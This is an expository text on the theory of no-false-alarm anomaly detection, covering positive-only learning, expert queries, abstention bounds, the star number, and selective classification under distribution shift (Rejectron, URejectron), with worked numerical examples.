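The closure algorithm applies the half rule to positive examples alone. It outputs the closure, which is the intersection of the positive regions of all hypotheses that fit those examples.

Suppose a login session is an intrusion exactly when it has all of certain features, but nobody knows which ones. Investigators have confirmed three intrusions:

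- one at night, from a foreign address, on a new device, with a large download
- one at night, from a foreign address, on a new device
- one at night, from a foreign address, with a large download

Every required feature must appear in all three examples, so only "at night" and "from a foreign address" can be required. The closure algorithm flags every session with both features, and none of these alarms can be false. If only the foreign address is required, the detector misses daytime intrusions until one appears among the examples.

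The closure never contains a false positive, but it may be too small to be useful. Natarajan in 1987 and Shvaytser in 1990 worked out when it is large enough. Take the hypothesis class and add every region that results from intersecting finitely many of its members. This larger class is called the intersection closure. A class is learnable from positive examples alone, with no false positives, if and only if its intersection closure has a bounded VC dimension. (For d yes-or-no features, the VC dimension may grow with d, but no faster than a polynomial.) According to Hanneke and colleagues, if that VC dimension is v, the closure algorithm needs on the order of

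(v log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

positive examples.

The login rules meet this condition. A session satisfies two rules exactly when it has all the features on both lists, so the intersection of two rules is also a login rule. With d possible features, the VC dimension is d.

Half-planes fail it, because their intersections include all convex polygons, which have infinite VC dimension. For any finite set of points on a circle, we can choose any subset and find a convex polygon that contains only those points. Suppose all the anomalies lie on a circle inside the true anomalous half-plane. The convex hull of the known anomalies touches the circle only at those examples, so the detector misses practically every new anomaly, even after a million examples. Garov and Chaudhuri use the same circle, with normal data on it, to show why convexity is not enough in the fourth row of the table.

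Allowing some false positives would not make more classes learnable, because the obstacle is the lack of negative examples. Ben-David and colleagues describe the version in which the learner still sees only positive examples but may make a few errors of both kinds. The condition for learnability is the same, and the closure algorithm still works. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) notes that the condition doesn't change even if positive inputs are guaranteed to make up a minimum share of the data.

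All this assumes that the learner may output any region. Ben-David and colleagues show that a stricter condition applies if the learner must output a member of the hypothesis class, and that some classes can then be learned only with randomness. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) shows that, without randomness, it can be impossible to settle from the usual axioms of mathematics whether such a learner exists. A detector can avoid these difficulties because its alarm region doesn't have to be a member of the class.

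### What questions to an expert add

A detector that learns only from examples has to wait for informative inputs, but one that can question an expert can choose which inputs to ask about. Suppose the highest normal reading is 30 °C and the lowest known anomaly above it is 42 °C. The detector asks whether 36 °C is normal, then keeps asking about the midpoint of the range that is still undecided. Ten questions shrink that range from 12 degrees to about 0.01.

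Natarajan and Shvaytser's condition covers only learners that ask no questions. Hanneke and colleagues give the condition for Valiant's full model when inputs have d yes-or-no features. A class is learnable if and only if, for every set of positive examples that some hypothesis fits, there is a short series of questions whose answers prove that all the examples are positive. The number of questions must be at most polynomial in d, and each may depend on the earlier answers.

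For the login rules, the detector needs the answer to only one question: would a session with only the shared features, "at night" and "from a foreign address", be an intrusion? The answer must be yes, since every required feature is among them. Any rule that agrees with this answer also classifies all the confirmed intrusions as intrusions, however many there are.

The learner that Hanneke and colleagues describe works in three steps:

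1. It collects a sample of positive examples.
2. It asks the series of questions for that sample.
3. It outputs the intersection of all hypotheses that agree with the answers.

The output contains no false positives, because the true rule agrees with the answers. If the sample is large enough, the output is also very likely to cover most future positives from the same distribution, because it covers the whole sample and is one of at most 2^((d+1)(k+1)) possible outputs with k questions.

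Half-planes become learnable once the detector can query an expert for labels. Hanneke and colleagues draw the convex hull of the known anomalies and, for each corner of the hull, build a triangle that contains it. Two sides extend the edges that meet at that corner, and a third line closes the triangle. At the corner nearest the boundary of the true half-plane, the two extended edges open away from the boundary, so a triangle there can lie entirely on the anomalous side. Which corner is nearest is unknown, but the detector can query the expert on the three vertices of each triangle. If all three are anomalous, so is everything between them, and the detector can safely flag the whole triangle. Triangles have a small VC dimension, so a triangle that contains all the known anomalies will also contain most new ones.

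The same idea works with d numerical features, using the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. Up to constant factors, Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm needs

- (d² log d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε positive examples, and
- d³ log³ d · log(1/(εδ)) questions.

Reducing the permitted share of missed anomalies from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the bound on examples by at least ten when d is large, but the number of questions grows only logarithmically as that share shrinks. Any method needs at least on the order of d examples or questions. The algorithm can take a very long time to run, and it is not known whether a fast one exists.

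The questions may also be hard to answer. The vertices of a triangle can lie far from any reading the machine has produced, and an expert may not know whether such a reading would be normal.

If every feature is yes-or-no, linear classifiers are not learnable even with queries. Each possible input is then a corner of a d-dimensional cube, and a linear classifier can separate any one corner from all the others. Numerical features allow queries about points between the corners, but a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a session took place at night, has no values in between.

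### A simple class that no one can learn

No learner can succeed if the hypotheses can separate a single input from all the others. Suppose a login system has at most one valid password and treats every other string as an anomaly. The hypotheses are "every string is wrong" and, for each string, "every string except this one is wrong". This class is very simple, with a VC dimension of 1. The detector receives examples of wrong attempts and can query whether any particular string is wrong. It must flag most wrong attempts without ever flagging the password.

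Hanneke and colleagues prove that this is impossible. The detector cannot safely flag a string that it has neither seen nor asked about, because that string could be the password. If passwords are strings of d bits, proving that all of them are wrong takes 2^d questions, or more than a trillion for 40 bits. With infinitely many strings, no fixed number of examples and questions is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri use almost the same class, with a single anomaly hidden among normal inputs, to disprove an earlier conjecture that a finite VC dimension makes anomalies learnable from normal data.

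A different kind of question can make such a class learnable. In one of Hanneke and colleagues' examples, the detector can in effect also ask whether the password comes at or before a given string in alphabetical order. With 1,000 wrong attempts in the sample, it needs about ten such questions to find the two neighbouring attempts that the password must lie between. It can then flag every string outside that gap, and if the sample is large enough, few future attempts will fall inside it. For classes over infinitely many inputs, though, no one has yet found the exact condition under which questions are enough.

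A normal example would help far more than any of these questions, because one successful login reveals the password and the detector can then flag every other string.

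## How many anomalies does the guarantee cost?

If the problem is realizable, a detector that follows the unanimity rule never classifies an anomaly as normal, so it misses an anomaly only by abstaining on it. A limit on how often it abstains therefore limits how many anomalies it can miss. These limits hold only if the labelled examples are a random sample of the inputs the detector will later receive. When new kinds of anomalies appear, the detector may miss more than the limit, but its alarms remain correct.

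### A limit on abstentions

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a limit for finite hypothesis classes. Suppose the class F contains |F| rules, there are |X| possible inputs, and the detector has m labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its coverage is then at least

1 − (ln 2 · min(|F|, |X|) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100 rules, at least 100 possible inputs, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the detector classifies at least 99.26% of inputs and abstains on at most 0.74%. Doubling the number of examples halves the maximum abstention rate.

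The proof considers every group of rules that one could pick from the class:

1. Call a group bad if its members fail to agree on at least a share ε of inputs.
2. Each random example has a chance of at least ε of landing where the members of a given bad group disagree. Its label then eliminates at least one of them.
3. The whole group therefore survives all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
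4. There are at most 2^|F| groups, so the probability that any bad group survives whole is at most 2^|F| · e^(−εm).
5. The version space is itself a group that has survived whole. Setting the probability in step 4 equal to δ and solving for ε gives the largest share of inputs on which its members can disagree.

If there are fewer possible inputs than rules, the proof counts sets of inputs instead, which is where the minimum comes from.

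An ordinary learner must answer on every input, and may use any rule that fits the examples. The proof for such a learner only has to consider single rules. A rule with an error rate above ε survives with probability at most e^(−εm), and there are |F| rules rather than 2^|F| groups. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate is then at most

(ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / m,

or about 0.09% with the same numbers. So the ordinary learner may be wrong on 0.09% of inputs, while the no-mistake detector may have to abstain on eight times as many.

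### From coverage to detection rate

A coverage of 99.26% sounds high, but it may be worth nothing if anomalies are rare. Let π be the share of inputs that are anomalous. In the worst case, every undecided input is an anomaly, so the coverage limit guarantees only that

detection rate ≥ 1 − (1 − coverage)/π.

If π is 0.1%, the undecided 0.74% of inputs could include every anomaly, and the right-hand side is negative. To guarantee a detection rate of 90%, the detector must abstain on no more than 0.01% of inputs, which takes about 739,000 examples.

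An ordinary learner has the same problem, since all its errors could be missed anomalies, but it needs fewer examples. The table shows how many examples are needed to guarantee 90% detection with 99% confidence when 0.1% of inputs are anomalous.

| Rules in the class | No-mistake detector | Ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115,000 | 69,000 |
| 100 | 739,000 | 92,000 |
| 10,000 | 69 million | 138,000 |
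| 1,000,000 | 6.9 billion | 184,000 |

The ordinary learner in the table makes at most 100 errors on a million inputs that include 1,000 anomalies. Even if all those errors are false alarms, fewer than one alarm in ten is false. For an operator who can accept that rate, a guarantee of no false alarms may not be worth the anomalies it would miss when the hypothesis class is large.

These numbers are so large partly because anomalies are so rare. A random sample of 739,000 inputs contains about 739 anomalies, and those alone would be enough for the detector. The same proof works on anomalies only, if a group of rules counts as bad when at least a share ε of anomalies are each missed by one or more of its rules. With 100 rules, 739 confirmed anomalies then guarantee 90% detection with 99% confidence, whatever π is. An operator with good records of past faults may therefore not need to label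 hundreds of thousands of ordinary events, as long as future faults follow the same distribution as the recorded ones.

The detector often does better than this limit, because the undecided inputs usually include many normal ones. If anomalies were as common among the undecided inputs as elsewhere, the detector with 10,000 examples would flag at least 99.26% of all anomalies. The actual share is probably between the limit and this figure, because undecided inputs tend to lie near the boundary between normal and anomalous, where anomalies may be more common than average.

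The limit also depends only on how many rules there are, and ignores how they are related. Take the login rules, under which a session is an intrusion if it has all of certain features. With 20 possible features there are about a million rules, and guaranteeing 90% detection under the same conditions would take 7.3 billion examples. But the overlap of two possible intrusion regions is always a possible intrusion region too. For classes of this kind, Hanneke proves that with probability at least 1 − δ the missed anomalies make up at most a share

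(21d + 16 ln(3/δ)) / m

of all inputs, where d is the VC dimension, here 20. This brings the requirement down to about 5.1 million examples, and it applies to infinite classes as well. It does not help in the same way with normal intervals and boxes. There it is the normal regions whose overlaps stay in the class, so the formula limits how many normal inputs the detector fails to recognise, and leaves open how many anomalies it misses.

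### Problems that force the detector to abstain

No limit that depends only on the number of rules can be much better than El-Yaniv and Wiener's. Their proof uses a class in which each rule singles out one input. Suppose a machine can report 101 status codes. One is very common and always normal. One of the other 100 signals a fault, but nobody knows which, so there are 100 rules. A normal example of a rare code eliminates only the rule that labels that code as the fault. Until the fault code appears in the examples, any rare code not yet seen could be the fault code, so the detector has to abstain on all of them.

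El-Yaniv and Wiener choose the frequencies of the codes so that, with probability at least δ, at least half of the rare codes are still undecided after m examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the detector has at least a 1% chance of abstaining on 0.12% of inputs or more, about a sixth of the 0.74% that the general limit allows. When this happens, the fault code is among the undecided ones, so the detector misses every fault despite its high coverage.

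An ordinary learner does better here because it can guess, picking any rule that fits. That rule can be wrong about only two codes, the real fault code and the one it wrongly identifies as the fault. The no-mistake detector has to allow for every rule that still fits.

With an infinite class, coverage can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this for linear classifiers, with inputs spread evenly along two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the brackets in ")(". Inputs on the left arc are normal and those on the right arc are anomalous, so many straight lines separate them. For a new input on the right arc, a line very close to the tangent at that point can separate the new input and the whole left arc from every example on the right arc. This line fits all the examples but classifies the new input as normal, so the detector cannot raise an alarm.

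The same holds for every other point on either arc, except exact repeats of examples, which have probability zero. The detector therefore abstains on everything, however many examples it has. The normal examples, which it lacked in the earlier case of anomalies on a circle, do not help.

Ordinary learning is easy on the same arcs. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, so by a classical bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener quote, any line that fits 10,000 examples has an error rate below 0.7%, with 99% confidence. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning, but it does not guarantee any coverage for a no-mistake detector.

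### The examples that determine the version space

Many training examples are redundant. In the first thermometer example, readings of 61, 64 and 70 °C were normal, and 52 and 83 °C were anomalous. Every interval that contains 61 and 70 also contains 64, so removing the 64 °C reading leaves the version space unchanged. El-Yaniv and Wiener use the term "version space compression set" for the smallest subset of the training examples that leaves the same version space as the full set. Its size, written n̂, is 4 here.

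The smaller this set is compared with the whole sample, the less often the detector abstains. Hanneke gives a short argument for this. Take m + 1 random examples, remove one, and let the detector classify it using the other m. If the detector abstains, the removed label does not follow from the rest, so that example must belong to the compression set. This can be true of at most n̂ of the m + 1 examples. A new input is no different from a randomly removed example, so

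average abstention rate with m examples ≤ (average n̂ for m + 1 examples) / (m + 1).

The argument also works if we count only anomalies. On average, the share of anomalies the detector misses is at most the expected number of anomalies in the compression set divided by the expected number in the sample. For a machine with one normal interval, once the detector has a normal example, the compression set contains at most two anomalies, the nearest one on each side of the interval. About 20 known anomalies are therefore enough to detect 90% of anomalies on average. If anomalies make up 0.1% of inputs, a random sample of 20,000 readings contains about 20 of them.

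This is an average over possible samples, and an unlucky sample can do worse. A direct calculation for intervals shows that guaranteeing 90% detection with 99% confidence takes about 66,000 readings. The general theorem is much looser. Hanneke proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate is at most

(16/m) · (2n̂ + ln(3/δ)),

where n̂ is now the largest size that the compression set reached as the examples came in. With n̂ = 4, this formula asks for 2.2 million readings. An engineer with a simple class would do better to work out the detection rate directly than to rely on the general constants.

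For linear classifiers, an example can belong to the compression set only if it is a corner of the convex hull of the normal examples or of the anomalies. On the two arcs every example is a corner, so the set contains the entire sample and the limit is useless. In most data, many examples lie well inside the hull. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider inputs from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds of points, with a straight line (or a hyperplane) still separating normal inputs from anomalies. With d features, the average number of corners then grows no faster than (ln m)^(d−1), up to a constant factor. They conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of inputs on which the detector abstains is at most of the order of

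(ln m)^(d²) / (m · δ^((d+3)/2)).

For any fixed number of features, this falls to zero as m grows, so coverage approaches 100%. El-Yaniv and Wiener take this as a strong sign that perfect selective classification could be useful in practice. But with two features, δ = 0.01 and the unknown constant set to 1, the formula falls below 100% only after about 35 billion examples.

Combining their count of corners with Hanneke's argument gives a much better figure for the average abstention rate, of the order of (ln m)^(d−1)/m. Ignoring the constant again, this is about 0.09% for two features and 10,000 examples. But with a million examples, it is still about 50% for six features and exceeds 100% for ten. Real detectors might abstain less, but the theory guarantees high coverage only with few features or an enormous number of examples.

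*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) derives further bounds on the size of the compression set for linear classifiers on Gaussian mixtures and for boxes when the features are independent. Such assumptions about the data affect only how often the detector answers, not whether its alarms are correct.

### The star number

Someone who knows nothing about the distribution needs a limit that depends only on the hypothesis class. The detector abstains exactly on the disagreement region, which is the set of inputs on which at least two rules in the version space disagree. How fast this region must shrink depends on the star number, which *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduced to study learners that choose which inputs to have labelled.

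The star number is the largest s for which there are s inputs x₁, …, xₛ and s + 1 rules h₀, h₁, …, hₛ such that, for each i from 1 to s, hᵢ disagrees with h₀ on xᵢ and agrees with it on the other listed inputs. If there is no largest s, the star number is infinite.

In the class of single cut-offs, a reading is anomalous if it is at or above some unknown temperature. If h₀ has its cut-off at 40 °C and the listed inputs are 39 and 41 °C, then moving the cut-off down to 39 °C changes only the verdict on 39 °C, and moving it up to 42 °C changes only the verdict on 41 °C. A third input at 43 °C could not be added to the list, because any cut-off that makes 43 °C normal also makes 41 °C normal. The star number is therefore 2, although the class contains infinitely many rules.

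A large star number can force the detector to abstain. Suppose h₀ is the true rule and the s listed inputs are equally common. For every listed input xᵢ missing from the examples, the rule hᵢ fits all the data and disagrees with h₀ on xᵢ, so the detector must abstain there. With m examples, it can answer on at most m of the s inputs. If the star number is infinite, we can choose s to be a thousand times m, and coverage is then at most 0.1%.

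A finite star number rules this out. Hanneke and Yang prove that the compression set never contains more than s examples, so the average abstention rate is at most s/(m + 1). Hanneke adds that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rate is at most

(21s + 16 ln(3/δ)) / m.

For cut-offs and 10,000 examples, the average abstention rate is at most 0.02%, and the limit with 99% confidence is 1.3%. Together, the two arguments show that a single limit on abstention can hold for all distributions and fall to zero as examples accumulate if and only if the star number is finite. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) state this result in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* and note that the star number is infinite for most classes of interest. Abstention can still fall to zero on some distributions when the star number is infinite. For example, linear classifiers have an infinite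 star number, but the detector's coverage approaches 100% on Gaussian mixtures.

The star number is at least the VC dimension and can be far larger. In the password class, h₀ rejects every string and each hᵢ accepts exactly one, so the VC dimension is 1 but the star number is the number of possible strings. A large star number matters much less to an ordinary learner. Hanneke shows that if the VC dimension is finite, the worst-case error rate of learners that pick any rule fitting the data falls in proportion to 1/m when the star number is finite, and to (ln m)/m when it is infinite.

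### What the star number means for normal ranges

Normal intervals have an infinite star number too. Let h₀ be a narrow interval that contains none of the listed readings, and let each hᵢ be a narrow interval around one of them. If all the examples are anomalies, any unseen reading might be normal. But a detector usually has plenty of normal examples, and Hanneke and Yang's proof also shows that the list can contain at most four readings if h₀ classifies at least one of them as normal. So for a machine with one normal range, the infinite star number is not a problem once the detector has seen a normal reading.

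A minimum width also makes the star number finite, which limits how often the detector abstains. Hanneke and Yang show that if intervals must cover at least a share w of the possible range, the star number is at least 2/w, rounded down, and at most 2 more than that. Suppose a machine runs between 0 and 100 °C and its normal range is at least 10 degrees wide. The star number is then between 20 and 22. It is about 20 because a 10-degree interval centred on one reading leaves out its neighbours if readings are slightly more than 5 degrees apart. With 10,000 examples, the detector therefore abstains on at most 0.22% of inputs on average, whatever the distribution.

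Boxes are harder because normal examples do not remove the problem. Suppose normal readings from two sensors fill the box from (0,0) to (10,10), and every anomaly lies on the line a + b = 30 with both readings above 10, such as (12,18), (15,15) and (18,12). The smallest rectangle around the normal readings and (15,15) contains no other point on that line, and the same is true for every other anomaly. A box could therefore contain all the normal readings and a new anomaly while excluding every earlier anomaly, so the detector cannot flag the new one without risking a false alarm. Even after a million examples of each kind, it detects only exact repeats. If the anomalies were scattered over the area above and to the right of the box, those close to (10,10) would let the detector flag many of the others.

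Widening the hypothesis class can also stop the detector from flagging anomalies. Goel and colleagues consider a class that allows two intervals, where inputs from the second are very rare. Suppose a machine normally runs between 20 and 30 °C, with known anomalies at 5 and 42 °C. If the class allows only one normal range, the detector flags 95 °C. If the engineer allows a second range for some rare maintenance mode, 95 °C could belong to a narrow normal range with no observed examples, so the detector does not flag it. The same applies to every other temperature except exact repeats of known anomalies.

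A few well-chosen examples let the detector raise alarms again. If the engineer runs the maintenance mode and records normal readings between 60 and 70 °C, the known anomaly at 42 °C shows that these belong to a separate range, so both ranges are accounted for. With another known anomaly, at 90 °C, the detector can again flag 95 °C, because a normal reading there would require a third range.

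## What happens when new data differ from the training data?

The previous section's limits on missed anomalies hold only if new inputs follow the same distribution as the training examples. The distribution often shifts because machines wear out, seasons change and intruders find new methods. Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q the distribution of the new ones. Statisticians call it covariate shift when Q differs from P but the true rule stays the same.

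### Alarms stay correct, but detection can fall to zero

The alarms of a no-mistake detector remain correct under any covariate shift, because the proof that unanimous verdicts are correct doesn't depend on probability. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* points out that this is true even if P and Q have no inputs in common, a case in which many other theories of distribution shift guarantee nothing.

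The detection rate has no such protection. In the earlier example, the machine's normal readings run from 20 to 30 °C, and the detector raises an alarm at or below 5 °C and at or above 42 °C. Suppose every past fault heated the machine above 42 °C, so the detector caught them all. If a clogged filter then causes a new fault that heats the machine only to 36–40 °C, the detector misses every case until someone labels one of these readings as anomalous.

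*Reliable learning in challenging environments* measures how well coverage carries over from P to Q. Take all the rules that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of training inputs, and find the share of new inputs on which these rules do not all agree. Divide that share by r. The largest value of this ratio over all r > ε is the disagreement coefficient from P to Q, written Θ. With on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension, the average coverage on new inputs is at least

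1 − Θε − δ.

Suppose readings above 50 °C are anomalous, each rule in the hypothesis class is a single cut-off, and the training readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100 °C. Rules that are wrong on at most a share r of these readings have cut-offs within 100r degrees of the true one, so they disagree only inside a band 200r degrees wide. If new readings are spread like the old ones, a share 2r of them falls in this band, and Θ is 2. If the new readings are instead spread evenly between 45 and 55 °C, the share is 20r and Θ is 20, so the detector may abstain ten times as often. An operator usually cannot calculate Θ in advance, because it depends on the true rule and on Q.

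If the true rule changes, alarms can be false. For example, a new cooling system might move the machine's normal range to 35–50 °C, and the detector would then raise false alarms from 42 °C upwards. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that more unlabelled readings give a better estimate of Q but cannot reveal which labelling rule applies. The operator therefore needs new labels, or another reason to believe the rule is unchanged.

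### Looking at the new inputs before answering

Most selective classifiers abstain when a model's confidence is low, which works less well when new data differ from the training data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested such classifiers on photographs with increasing levels of artificial corruption, and on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the difference from the training data grew, the classifiers became worse at separating easy inputs from hard ones and became "over-confidently wrong".

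*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) explains why a classifier that makes occasional errors is unsafe if it decides where to abstain before it sees the new data. An adversary who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it repeatedly. The unanimity rule avoids this problem because it makes no errors, but on some distributions it abstains on every input.

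Goldwasser and colleagues look for a method that makes a few errors but abstains much less often. Their learner receives a batch of unlabelled new inputs before it selects which ones to classify. One of their motivating examples is a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019. A single scan of a patient with COVID-19 may look unremarkable, but a cluster of similar new scans is suspicious.

The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h answers, and it rejects every input outside S. In this literature, rejecting an input means abstaining on it. Two rates measure its performance:

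- the rejection rate on P, which is the probability that an input drawn from P lies outside S
- the error rate on Q, which is the probability that an input drawn from Q lies in S and h classifies it wrongly.

A learner PQ-learns a hypothesis class if, for every P, every Q and every true rule in the class, the two rates add up to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. The definition counts rejections on P because no learner can limit them on Q. If the examples give no information about the correct labels of any of the new inputs, the learner should reject them all.

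### Rejectron and URejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' main algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows when the problem is realizable:

1. It trains a classifier h that fits all the labelled examples, and starts with every input in S.
2. Among the rules that also fit all the examples, it finds the rule c that disagrees with h on the most batch inputs still in S.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, it removes from S every input on which they disagree and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

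Step 2 needs only an ordinary training program that finds the rule with the fewest errors. With n labelled examples and n batch inputs, Rejectron gives the program n + 1 copies of each labelled example and one copy of each remaining batch input, labelled with the opposite of h's answer. Getting one labelled example wrong then counts as n + 1 errors, while getting the whole batch wrong counts as at most n. The program therefore finds a rule that fits all the labelled examples and differs from h on as many batch inputs as possible.

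Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When Rejectron stops, its wrong answers make up at most a share ε of the batch. The true rule fits all the training examples, so if there were more wrong answers, it would disagree with h on more than a share ε of the batch, and step 2 would have found it or a rule that disagrees even more. Rejectron rarely rejects inputs from P because S always contains every training input, and new inputs from P mostly resemble those.

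Both h and c belong to the version space, so Rejectron rejects an input only if classifiers in the version space label it differently. It therefore answers on every input where the unanimity rule would, and often on others. It can make errors only on these additional inputs.

A second algorithm, URejectron, does not use the labels. In each round it looks for two rules that agree on every training input but disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree. A user can combine the resulting set S with a separately trained classifier, including one with more than two classes. But URejectron may reject inputs unnecessarily, and its training program must handle the harder task of fitting disagreements between pairs of rules.

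### When a rejection serves as the alarm

When all the training examples are normal, ordinary learning is trivial because the rule "everything is normal" fits them perfectly. Goldwasser and colleagues call this "anomaly detection" setting useful, for example for finding illegal images when none are available for training.

They illustrate it with a class in which the anomalies fill a single unknown interval, such as a band of speeds at which a motor vibrates dangerously. If all the training speeds were normal, the band must lie in a gap between two neighbouring training speeds, or beyond the lowest or highest one. The detector rejects every gap that contains more than k batch inputs and classifies everything else as normal. Since all the anomalies lie in one gap, it misses at most k of them.

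When trained on normal data alone, Rejectron never outputs "anomalous", so its rejections have to serve as alarms, unlike the abstentions in earlier sections. These alarms are weaker evidence of an anomaly than those from the half rule, which requires every rule in the version space to classify the input as anomalous. Rejectron flags an input if even one of those rules does, provided that enough of the batch lies in the region that rule classifies as anomalous. Its false alarms are therefore bounded but not zero.

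Some false alarms happen by chance. Suppose the detector has 1,000 training speeds and a batch of 1,000 new ones, all normal and from the same distribution. A false alarm requires more than k consecutive speeds from the batch when all 2,000 are sorted together. With k = 20, the probability that a given run of 21 speeds comes entirely from the batch is below 1 in 2²¹. The sorted list contains 1,980 runs of that length, so the chance of any false alarm is below 0.1%. With k = 10, the same calculation gives an upper bound of only about 97%.

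Other false alarms happen because normal data have changed. If a new product requires the motor to run at a safe speed it has never used, the detector raises an alarm once the batch contains more than k such readings. A no-mistake detector would not raise these false alarms, but the bound on false alarms doesn't limit them because it covers only inputs drawn from P.

Goldwasser and colleagues note that a classifier may more often reject examples from groups of people who are scarce in the training data. They recommend collecting more diverse data instead of relying on rejection.

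Waiting for a batch also delays the alarm. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a service could classify images immediately and run the detector once a day to find those it should have blocked.

### How many errors the theory allows

With n labelled examples and n batch inputs, Rejectron's rejection rate on P is at most ε\* and its error rate on Q at most 2ε\*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

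ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Apart from the logarithm, this is of order √(d/n). For the motor, d is 2. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limits are 13% for rejections on P and 26% for errors on Q. With a million examples they are 1.5% and 3.1%.

These limits are of little use if anomalies are rare. In the opening example of a million events, a detector could miss all ten anomalies and still be far below the 3.1% limit, and the 1.5% limit would allow about 15,000 false alarms.

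An operator can choose a different balance. If missed anomalies may make up a share ε of the batch, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of false alarms in a normal batch is at most

(2d log₂(2n)/ε + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

To limit false alarms to 0.1% with a million examples, the operator must set ε to about 8.4%. The detector is then certain to catch some of the anomalies only if they make up more than 8.4% of the batch, so it suits sudden, widespread changes much better than rare faults. In exchange, the guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the algorithm, the examples and the true rule, and can replace any number of inputs in the batch. The guarantee then limits false alarms among the inputs the adversary left alone.

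Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on the order √(d/n). Suppose a machine can report 80,000 status codes, all equally common in training. Two of the first 400 codes signal faults, but nobody knows which, and the new data contain only those 400 codes in equal proportions. With 10,000 examples, there is at least an even chance that 200 or more of the 400 codes never appeared in training, including at least one of the fault codes. The learner cannot tell these unseen codes apart, so it has three options:

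- It can reject them all. They make up at least 200/80,000, or 0.25%, of P.
- It can classify them all as normal. It then misses at least one fault code, which makes up 1/400, or 0.25%, of Q.
- It can classify them all as anomalous, and be wrong on nearly half of Q.

In general, the smallest of these losses is √(d/(32n)). More unlabelled inputs cannot reduce it, since this example already gives the learner Q. Halving the loss takes four times as many labelled examples, whereas without shift an ordinary learner needs about twice as many to halve its error rate.

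Imperfect labels make the problem harder. If even the best rule in the class may disagree with 1% of the labels, then for some classes no learner can keep both rates below √(0.01/8), or about 3.5%, however much data it has.

### How many new inputs the detector rejects

The number of rejections on new data depends on how far Q is from P. The total variation distance between them is

|P − Q| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, taken over all inputs x.

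This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + |P − Q|.

This is because we can draw an input from Q by drawing one from P and replacing it with probability |P − Q|. The detector rejects the result only if it would have rejected the original input or if we replaced that input.

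If 98% of new inputs come from P and 2% from a new fault, the distance is at most 2%, so a detector that rejects 0.5% of P rejects at most 2.5% of the new inputs. Conversely, if the detector rejects 10% of new inputs, the distance must be at least 9.5%. The operator then knows that the data have changed, though the new inputs may still be harmless.

The inequality can greatly overstate how many examples are rejected. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies edible mushrooms, trained on 100 equally common species. The new data contain ten equally common species, nine of which were in the training data. The total variation distance is 0.91, mainly because the nine familiar species are more common in the new data. But a detector that never rejects a familiar species rejects at most 10% of the mushrooms, the share that belongs to the new species.

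### An experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified URejectron on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. For the rest of the second, they imitated a spammer by taking one misclassified image of each letter and adding 3,000 copies, each with a single pixel slightly changed.

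The simplified algorithm trained one model to distinguish training images from test images and rejected images the model scored as likely test images. At a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on either test set. Goldwasser and colleagues plot this as a curve but don't give exact rates.

For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but does not see the new inputs first. They set its target coverage to 70%.

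| Images | Rejected | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet did well on the capitals but failed on the repeated errors. The 76.78% is hard to explain, since it implies errors on 58% of a test set that was half ordinary letters. SelectiveNet would be a poor alarm even on the capitals. If it rejected ordinary letters in that set at the usual 21% rate, nearly a quarter of its rejections were false alarms.

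Goldwasser and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Half of each test set was new, a far larger change than most anomaly detectors face, so the results provide little evidence about rare anomalies.

### A fixed price for abstaining

In 2021, Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, gave each abstention a fixed price α, with an error costing 1. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution".) Their learner also receives a batch of n unlabelled inputs. It cannot calculate its true loss, because it doesn't know the true rule, but it can calculate the worst loss that any rule in the version space would imply. It abstains where this makes the worst loss as small as possible. They prove that the average loss per input is then at most

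α|P − Q| + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

This is about 0.016 when α = 0.1, the total variation distance is 10%, d = 2 and there are 10,000 examples. The second term is of order d/n, as in learning without shift. The lower bound of order √(d/n) does not apply because only abstentions on the new batch count against the learner. In the example with the status codes, the learner can abstain on all the unseen codes without their probability under P counting against it.

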